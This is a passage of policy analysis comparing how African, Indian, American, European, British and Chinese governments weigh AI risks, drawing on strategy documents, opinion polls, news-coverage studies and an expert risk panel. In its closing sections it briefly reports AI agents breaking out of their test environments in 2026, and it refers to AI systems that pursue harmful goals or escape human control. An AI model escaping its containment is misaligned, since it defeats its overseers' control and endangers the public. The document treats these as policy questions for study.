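Iluobe and Selvan used two sets of documents. The first contains 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten states and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. The second contains the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They considered analysing the texts by computer but judged the collection too small and too mixed, so they read each document in full and graded it by hand.

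They graded each strategy on its overall tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and risk, and how specific it is about institutions and enforcement. The tone is "enthusiastic" if the strategy treats AI as an opportunity, "instrumental" if it treats AI as a tool that needs managing, and "cautious" if it calls for restraint. They sorted the speeches by posture. "Development champions" talk about growth and say little about risk, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

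| Government | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
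| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
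| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Uganda | Not graded | Not graded | Low | Development champion |

The table leaves out the emphasis on development because it hardly varies. It was high in all 14 strategies and in every government's speeches except Morocco's, where it was medium. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub.

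When the documents discuss risks, they focus overwhelmingly on ones that already exist: disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. Their other category, "structural" risks, includes the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They found little sustained attention to any of the structural risks.

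Iluobe and Selvan judge that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI, in both its policy framework and its public statements. Kenya and Nigeria also take risk seriously, but they concentrate on harms that are already happening. Kenya's strategy deals with lost jobs, the power of platforms and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from Africans' data. Nigeria's includes a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks.

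Nine countries have safety grades for both their speeches and their strategies. Four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) have a lower grade for their speeches, and only South Africa has a higher one. Foreign donors and advisers helped write some of these strategies, including Rwanda's and Ghana's, and may have introduced some of the language about risk. Ministers' speeches are perhaps a better guide to what a government cares about, although ministers trying to attract investors have reasons to sound optimistic.

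The study covers only thirty-five documents from eleven issuers, about three each, so a single speech can change a country's grade. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and translation problems, and they do not report whether a second reader would have given the same grades. A "high" grade on safety means that ethics, governance and risk management are prominent, so a country can receive it without mentioning loss of control of AI. The two categories of risk, proximate and structural, also overlap. Iluobe and Selvan count Kenya's worries about data colonialism and platform power as proximate, although these resemble the dependence and concentrated power that they call structural. If those worries were counted as structural, Kenya might look like a country that thinks seriously about long-term risks but fears foreign companies more than loss of control of AI.

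They thank attendees of a 2026 effective altruism conference for ideas and conclude that African governments should pay more attention to safety, above all to structural risks. Their own views may have influenced the grades. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but another reader might have considered the same priorities sensible rather than neglectful. The finding about development is the most robust because it's so uniform that moderate disagreement over grading would hardly change it. It describes only the continent's most engaged governments, since most African states have no AI strategy.

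### AI in African elections

African governments have reasons to put disinformation first. Iluobe and Selvan mention altered audio clips and automated accounts that stirred up ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 election, though these predate ChatGPT and may have involved little AI. Shortly before Nigeria's presidential election in February 2023, a recording circulated in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar and his running mate seemed to plan to rig the vote. Fact-checkers judged that someone had manipulated it with AI. A similar clip in Slovakia seven months later became far better known.

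NewsGuard found a network of 171 accounts on X that used ChatGPT to write posts about Ghana's presidential election of December 2024. The posts supported Mahamudu Bawumia, the governing party's candidate, and opposed his rival, John Mahama. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a covert campaign about the same election. Mahama won with about 56% of the vote. As with many such operations, there is good evidence of an attempt to influence the election but no sign that it worked.

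Officials also have a personal interest in deepfakes because, as Iluobe and Selvan point out, deepfakes often target politicians. That interest can lead to measures that protect voters or measures that protect the politicians. In December 2024 unidentified men abducted several young Kenyans who had mocked President William Ruto online. One had shared an AI-made picture of Ruto in a coffin, which nobody could have mistaken for news. The police denied involvement, and those abducted reappeared in January.

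### Is safety a luxury for rich countries?

Economists call something a luxury if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Some argue that guarding against uncertain or distant AI dangers is a luxury in this sense, and that a government short of doctors, teachers and electricity is right to deal with those shortages first. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while people lack electricity.

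Iluobe and Selvan think this has some merit but raise two objections. First, they argue that the most important AI risks for Africa are current ones. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening there, and dependence on foreign technology is growing and will be hard to reverse. Second, they argue that politics partly creates the supposed trade-off between safety and growth. Optimistic talk makes caution look like an obstacle, and large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

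The first objection applies well to disinformation but hardly at all to loss of control. If the argument from poverty is that present needs should come before speculative ones, a government that fights election fakes and ignores runaway AI is acting consistently with it. The second objection is plausible, but companies can't be the whole explanation, since American companies have also spent much of 2026 warning governments about loss of control.

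The richer countries in the table don't consistently have higher grades, which is some evidence that attention to safety isn't a luxury. Rwanda and Ethiopia are among the poorest of the 13 but have medium-high grades for their strategies, while Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire, with two to three times Rwanda's income per person, have low ones. Nigeria has the same grade as Morocco with about a quarter of the income. But all 13 are poor by European standards, so the range is narrow, and writing a paragraph about risk costs almost nothing. The argument from poverty is stronger for testing models, because hiring people who can do it is expensive. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

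India's rules show that acting on present harms can also take little government effort, because the platforms do the work. But this requires a market too big for platforms to leave. If Benin ordered platforms to remove content within three hours, they might ignore the order or withdraw, though the African Union's members could bargain more successfully together.

Another explanation has more to do with influence than with income. Kenya has no frontier developers, so even a well-written Kenyan law on how to train advanced AI would apply to no one who trains it. Iluobe and Selvan accept that no country can deal with structural risks alone and that these risks require international coordination, so a country like Kenya can address them only through diplomacy.

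The value of AI diplomacy to Kenya depends much more on whether anyone listens to its diplomats than on how rich the country is. Kenya has about 56 million people, so if an extra $280,000 for AI diplomacy reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected benefit would be 56 Kenyan lives. The best malaria programmes are commonly estimated to save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money would also save 56 people if spent on them. Diplomacy is therefore the better use of the money only if it reduces the risk by more than one in a million. Nobody knows whether it would, and a government that trusts its malaria figures more can reasonably choose to fund bed nets instead.

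Other governments have sometimes listened to countries with little direct power over a problem. Small island states produce almost no greenhouse gases, yet their campaign helped put the 1.5°C limit into the 2015 Paris climate agreement. African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. The Paris agreement also suggests that such a success may change little, because the large emitters signed it and continued emitting.

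Besides diplomacy, a government can decide where AI agents may run inside its own country and insist on a manual override in hospitals, banks and power stations, as India's committee recommends. This wouldn't stop a laboratory in California from losing control of a model, but it could limit the damage when the model reached Nairobi or Mumbai. India also has leverage because foreign companies want to build data centres there. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion data centre in Visakhapatnam. A government that supplies the land and electricity for one could ask for inspections and a way to cut the power, though it may hesitate if it is competing for the investment.

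## What surveys, news coverage and expert ratings show about national differences

Indian and African leaders mostly talk about AI as an opportunity, and surveys suggest that many of their citizens agree. Opinion and policy are further apart in the United States, where people are among the most worried about AI but federal law places few requirements on the companies that build it. Data from many countries can help explain such differences, but researchers have seldom measured fear of losing control separately from other things people dislike about AI.

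### Which publics worry most

In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians.

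For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. "More excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any country.

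Brazil is among the most optimistic countries in one poll and among the most concerned in the other. The polls took place in different years, so opinion may have changed, but the questions also differ. A Brazilian can expect AI to make the country richer and still feel uneasy about encountering it in daily life. How worried a country appears relative to others depends partly on which question the pollster asks.

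Concern about AI may also depend on how much people have heard about it. According to Futurism's report on the Pew survey, roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Unfamiliarity could explain some of the calm in poorer countries. But educated adults were more likely to be excited about AI, so learning more about it doesn't simply frighten people.

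The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for AI research, draws on several large surveys. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans expect less and are more sceptical. A similar divide appears in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for which Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Income can't account for all of this, since South Korea is rich and had the least worried public in Pew's survey.

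### Questions about falsehoods and about control

Worry about false information is widespread. In the spring 2025 survey behind Pew's AI report, a median of 72% across the 25 countries called the spread of false information online a major threat to their country, rather than a minor threat or no threat. That was slightly higher than for terrorism or climate change. The question didn't mention AI, but Gillespie and colleagues did ask about AI and found that 64% worried about bots and AI-made content manipulating elections, and 87% wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation.

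Fear of losing control is also common, and not only among American executives. Zhang and Johnson list it among the most frequent worries in the Public First poll, along with lost jobs and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But that phrase could describe either a superhuman system that seizes power or an employer who lets software decide whom to fire, and only the first is loss of control in the sense that matters to Dario Amodei or the British government.

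Wording may explain why another firm found something different. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), an analysis of consumer surveys by Morning Consult, lists misinformation among the public's top concerns about AI and reports that fewer people worry about existential risk. "Existential risk" is a specialist's term, and someone who doesn't worry about it may still dislike the idea of a machine that nobody can switch off. A better test would describe both dangers in plain words and ask people in each country which one they want their government to deal with first.

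For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked experts to rank risks over the next two years and the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation came second over two years and fourth over ten, while "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" rose from 30th to fifth, the steepest climb of any risk. These rankings only partly fit the usual division between near-term information harms and long-term dangers from AI, because false information stays near the top in both periods. The AI item covers harm of any kind to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so an expert who chose it may have been thinking of unemployment rather than loss of control.

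The Forum separately asks business leaders about risks to their own countries. In the results published in January 2024, Indian executives ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk of the next two years. Executives in Romania and the United States ranked it between fourth and sixth, and British executives ranked it 11th. Romanian executives were already worried about it almost a year before the annulled election.

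Public opinion does not by itself explain how strictly countries regulate AI. If it did, the United States would have some of the strictest AI laws in the world and India some of the loosest. Public trust may instead affect how much resistance a government meets when it acts, whatever its reasons for acting. In Pew Research Center's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. A government with as much trust as India's can order platforms to remove posts within three hours and face little protest outside digital-rights groups. An American agency that tried this would probably be sued, and half the public would doubt its competence.

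### What newspapers wrote about, 2022 to 2024

News coverage is another measure of salience, and two studies by the same three researchers compare it across countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had the model GPT-4o pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise the negative ones and sort these into seven categories of risk. This left 12,385 articles, each of which could count in more than one category. Three of the seven matter here:

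| Country | Articles | Misinformation | AI safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 19.5% | 20.1% | 31.1% |
| Britain | 2,114 | 18.4% | 18.9% | 38.0% |
| India | 1,255 | 16.4% | 14.8% | 34.6% |
| Australia | 561 | 21.9% | 14.4% | 38.7% |
| Israel | 266 | 15.4% | 21.4% | 35.0% |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.9% | 18.4% | 32.5% |

News coverage differs less between countries than government positions do. The share of articles on misinformation varies by only 6.5 percentage points between the highest country and the lowest. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the margin of error at about one point for American articles and about five for Israeli and South African ones, so Israel's lead on safety failures is weak evidence of a real difference. But the gap between Australia and India on misinformation is too large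 to be explained by chance alone.

The differences in coverage could still come from the choice of outlets. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles and the Daily Maverick 72% of the South African ones, so the results for those countries describe the two newspapers more than national coverage. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, because many of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared. A few of the articles classed as American come from Channel NewsAsia, a broadcaster in Singapore.

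The categories don't match the two concerns well. "Misinformation" covers the loss of a shared reality and falsehoods that AI produces by accident, while deliberate disinformation falls under malicious use, with cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. The safety category includes systems that pursue their own goals and systems that work badly, so a story about a self-driving car that failed to brake would count. The American figure of 20.1% therefore doesn't measure how often American journalists wrote about loss of control.

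Coverage of malicious use differed more by political leaning within the United States than by country. Right-wing American outlets mentioned it in 43.1% of their articles, 12 points above the American average, while the six countries were at most 7.6 points apart. The percentages don't show that right-wing and left-wing outlets raised almost opposite worries under the same heading. Right-wing outlets accused the government of using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while left-wing ones feared that AI would help conspiracy theorists spread claims of voter fraud. On safety, right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape human control, and left-wing ones on chatbots whose guardrails break easily.

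The second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. It is more useful here because it counted "existential risks", including loss of control and misalignment, separately. These appeared in 7.2% of articles, while AI used for deception and manipulation, especially in politics, appeared in 18.5%.

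In coverage from before 2025, existential risks featured in 9.0% of articles in both Europe and the Middle East but only 6.7% in North America, even though most of the companies that warn about loss of control are American. The share was lowest in Africa, which is consistent with what Iluobe and Selvan found in African governments' speeches and strategies.

These regional gaps are small, however, and the sorting was less reliable than in the six-country study. GPT-4o averaged 0.60 out of 1 across all categories, compared with 0.90 in that study, on a standard score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases. In a category as rare as existential risk, a modest number of misfiled stories could produce a gap of two points. The study also has no articles from Latin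 America and none in Hindi, Arabic or French, and outlets that publish in English may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of their country's press.

The similarity between regions is the more robust result. In every region, harms to society, such as lost jobs and election fakes, were the most common category, appearing in between 43.0% and 55.6% of articles, followed by legal problems such as privacy and bias. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence and a shared sense of what makes news may lead English-language media to cover AI in similar ways. If so, newspapers in Delhi and Washington were giving readers similar accounts while the two governments diverged. Both samples end in October 2024, before Romania's annulled election and long before AI agents broke out of their test environments, so they include no coverage of either.

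### A panel of 272 experts

Experts might disagree less by country than newspapers do, since they read the same research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study in which experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. After reading each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, they could revise their answers.

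If companies and governments take no additional measures against AI's risks, experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. These figures are not a direct comparison of the dangers that divide governments, because neither category matches those dangers exactly. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, weapons design, hacking and self-copying, whether a criminal exploits them or a system uses them on its own. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. Election deepfakes belong to a third category, disinformation and influence, which 22.1% of the experts put among their three greatest concerns.

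The panel's misalignment category is closer to loss of control. Experts estimated that inexpensive, practical safeguards would cut the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment from about 17% to 9%.

The definition of "catastrophe" is also unusually broad. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina reached in 2005. Worldwide harms that can't be priced also qualify, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust or a permanent slide into authoritarian rule. An expert who rated false information may have imagined the collapse of democracy, while one who rated dangerous capabilities may have imagined a very expensive cyberattack. The researchers concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at hundreds of millions of deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and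 0.35% for 2030.

Even on this definition, the difference between dangerous capabilities and false information is less clear than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. Their average severity scores are nearly equal, at 3.49 and 3.44 on a scale where 5 is catastrophic. Mostly different people may also have rated the two risks, because experts rated only the fields they claimed to know. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 71 in false information. People who have spent years on a danger are likely to take it seriously, and the researchers acknowledge that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more alarmed than their colleagues.

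The panel is too unbalanced to show how opinion differs between regions. Of the 211 experts whose region was recorded, 91 were from North America and 76 from Europe, but only 17 were from Asia and two from Africa. About a quarter of the whole panel claimed expertise in false information. At that rate, four or five experts from Asia rated it, and perhaps none from Africa. A comparison between North America and Europe would involve only about 24 and 20 people. Judging by the uncertainty in the whole panel's estimate, those two groups would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage points to rule out chance, and the estimate is only 12.8%. Governments in Asia and Africa that are told what "international experts" think about AI risk are mostly getting the views of North Americans and Europeans.

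### Six explanations for what governments do

Neither public opinion nor news coverage closely matches policy, so the reasons for national differences must lie mostly elsewhere. Six explanations are plausible: whether a country hosts frontier developers, whether foreign states have interfered in its politics, its type of regime, its development needs, which experts reach its government, and its strategic interests. With only six governments or groups of governments to compare, no statistical test could separate these explanations. It helps to ask which case each explanation fits worst, and whether a government changed its policy while the supposed cause stayed the same.

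| Government | Hosts developers | Foreign interference | Type of regime | Development needs | Experts with access | Strategic interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partly | Poorly | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fits |
| European Union | Poorly | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| China | Partly | Poorly | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| Britain | Poorly | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
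| India | Fits | Poorly | Poorly | Fits | Poorly | Fits |
| African governments | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fits | Partly | Poorly |
| Worst fit | Britain | United States | India | Morocco | India | African governments |

These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a step.

### Frontier developers and foreign interference

Hosting the leading AI companies at best partly explains how seriously a government takes loss of control. It might matter because officials in those countries know the engineers and hear about accidents early. India and most African governments fit this explanation, since they have no such companies and say little about the danger. Britain fits worst, because it put loss of control on the diplomatic agenda in 2023 although its one leading laboratory belonged to an American company. The European Union has binding rules on the risk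 even though its best-known developer, Mistral, is well behind the leaders, while the United States relies on voluntary promises. Hosting also can't explain changes over time. Trump called fears of extinction a hoax on September 14, 2026, and signed an accord with the leading companies fifteen days later, although the United States hosted the same companies on both dates.

The presence of AI developers may do more to explain resistance to binding rules. The American and Chinese governments, which host most of the leading companies, have imposed few duties on them related to loss of control, whereas the EU has imposed more. Governments are understandably more willing to burden another country's industry than their own. California is an exception, because it hosts more of these companies than any country except China but has passed a binding law.

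Foreign interference would be expected to make a government worry about the information environment. Europe's concern is consistent with this, since it followed years of Russian campaigns, although Romania's annulled election could not have prompted the Digital Services Act, which the EU had adopted two years earlier. Foreign interference is a poor explanation for India's rules, because the fakes that preceded them came mostly from domestic politics or had no political purpose.

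This explanation fits the United States least well. Russian operatives hacked the Democratic Party and ran fake American accounts during the 2016 election, yet nine years later the White House told its standards agency to stop listing misinformation as a risk. The interference may have contributed to that decision. The investigation into it became an investigation of Trump's campaign, and many Republicans came to see talk of disinformation as an attack on the legitimacy of a president they had elected. Foreign interference seems to lead to lasting policy only where the main parties agree on who the victim was.

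### Regimes and development needs

China, the United States and Britain exactly fit the expectation that autocracies control what people say and democracies leave them alone. In the United States, a court struck down California's election deepfake laws, and in Britain most political lies are legal. India fits least well, because it has competitive elections and courts that overrule ministers, but gives platforms three hours to obey an order to remove a post. The EU falls in between, since it leaves most falsehoods legal but makes large platforms reduce the risks they create.

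How strongly a country's constitution protects speech is a better guide to its approach to deepfakes than whether it is a democracy. Indian law allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech for purposes such as public order, while the American First Amendment lists no exceptions. Differences in constitutional protection explain many of the differences between democracies on this issue.

A country's type of regime explains almost nothing about how seriously it takes loss of control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, who leads a one-party state, said that AI should always remain under human control. In November Andy Burnham, who leads a parliamentary democracy, asked other nations to agree to much the same thing.

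If development needs shape how countries weigh AI's risks, poorer countries should see AI mainly as an opportunity, deal with harms that have already arrived and leave speculative dangers to others. India's principle of "Innovation over Restraint", most African strategies and the optimism of Nigerians and Indians in the Public First poll all fit this explanation. Morocco is the clearest exception. Its income per person is far below any European country's and only about a third of China's, yet Iluobe and Selvan judge that it has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African state. Their study is small, so it shows that a poor country's government can choose to emphasise such risks, but not that many will.

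Rich governments use a version of the same argument. Trump objects to strict rules because they might let China catch up, and countries that fear falling behind can sound much like those trying to catch up. A government's position may depend on whether its leaders believe caution will slow growth, which is only loosely related to how rich the country already is.

### Experts with access and strategic interest

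Britain is the best evidence that the people a government listens to affect how it weighs AI risks. Rishi Sunak gave the work on frontier AI to people who already feared loss of control, and the summit's agenda reflected that fear. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the European code, and Andrew Yao, whom China's leaders respect, share it.

Governments choose their advisers, though, so access may result from what leaders already think. David Sacks had as much access to Trump as Amodei did in the autumn of 2026, and Trump's position on binding rules stayed closer to Sacks's. Britain offers a partial test because the advisers' institute, which Sunak founded, survived a change of the party in power. Burnham quoted the institute when he warned about loss of control in 2026. Unlike an individual adviser, who can lose influence overnight, an institute with its own staff and budget will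 keep briefing ministers who did not choose it.

India fits this explanation worst. The committee that wrote its guidelines listed loss of control among AI's risks, but the government's first summary left it out. Sam Altman and Amodei attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but its declaration did not mention loss of control. Indian officials had heard the argument from well-qualified people and gave priority to other concerns.

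Strategic interest leads governments to stress the dangers whose remedies would improve their position against other states. Britain wanted a diplomatic role after leaving the EU, China wants to look responsible and to weaken American export controls, the United States wants to keep its lead, and India wants more computing power. The EU fits this pattern only in part. Its rules fall mostly on foreign companies, which suits European competitors, but enforcing them risks retaliation from the United States.

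African governments are the hardest to explain by national interest. They depend on foreign AI more than the others do, so they would gain from making that dependence, and the power of a few companies, an international issue. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to either, with Kenya as a partial exception. These governments may well also have an interest in attracting investment and not offending investors. But citing that interest shows the weakness of the explanation, because almost any policy serves some interest that is easy to identify afterwards.

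The explanation that countries act mainly out of strategic interest would be more convincing if it made a testable prediction. If it is correct and Chinese models overtook American ones, the United States should become more interested in a verified slowdown and China less interested. If American officials still opposed limits after falling behind, something other than the race would have to explain their opposition.

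### The same news, different powers

The break-outs by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were close to a natural experiment, because governments received much the same news within a few weeks. The European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the White House negotiated voluntary promises, and Britain proposed an international compact. None of the six explanations accounts well for these differences, which instead match the legal powers each government already had. The EU's AI Office could demand documents, while no agency in Washington or London had a comparable power over frontier developers.

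China's internet regulator also applied the methods it had long used on platforms to chatbots. A government's first response to a new danger may therefore reflect the powers it acquired to deal with an earlier danger more than its fear of the new one.
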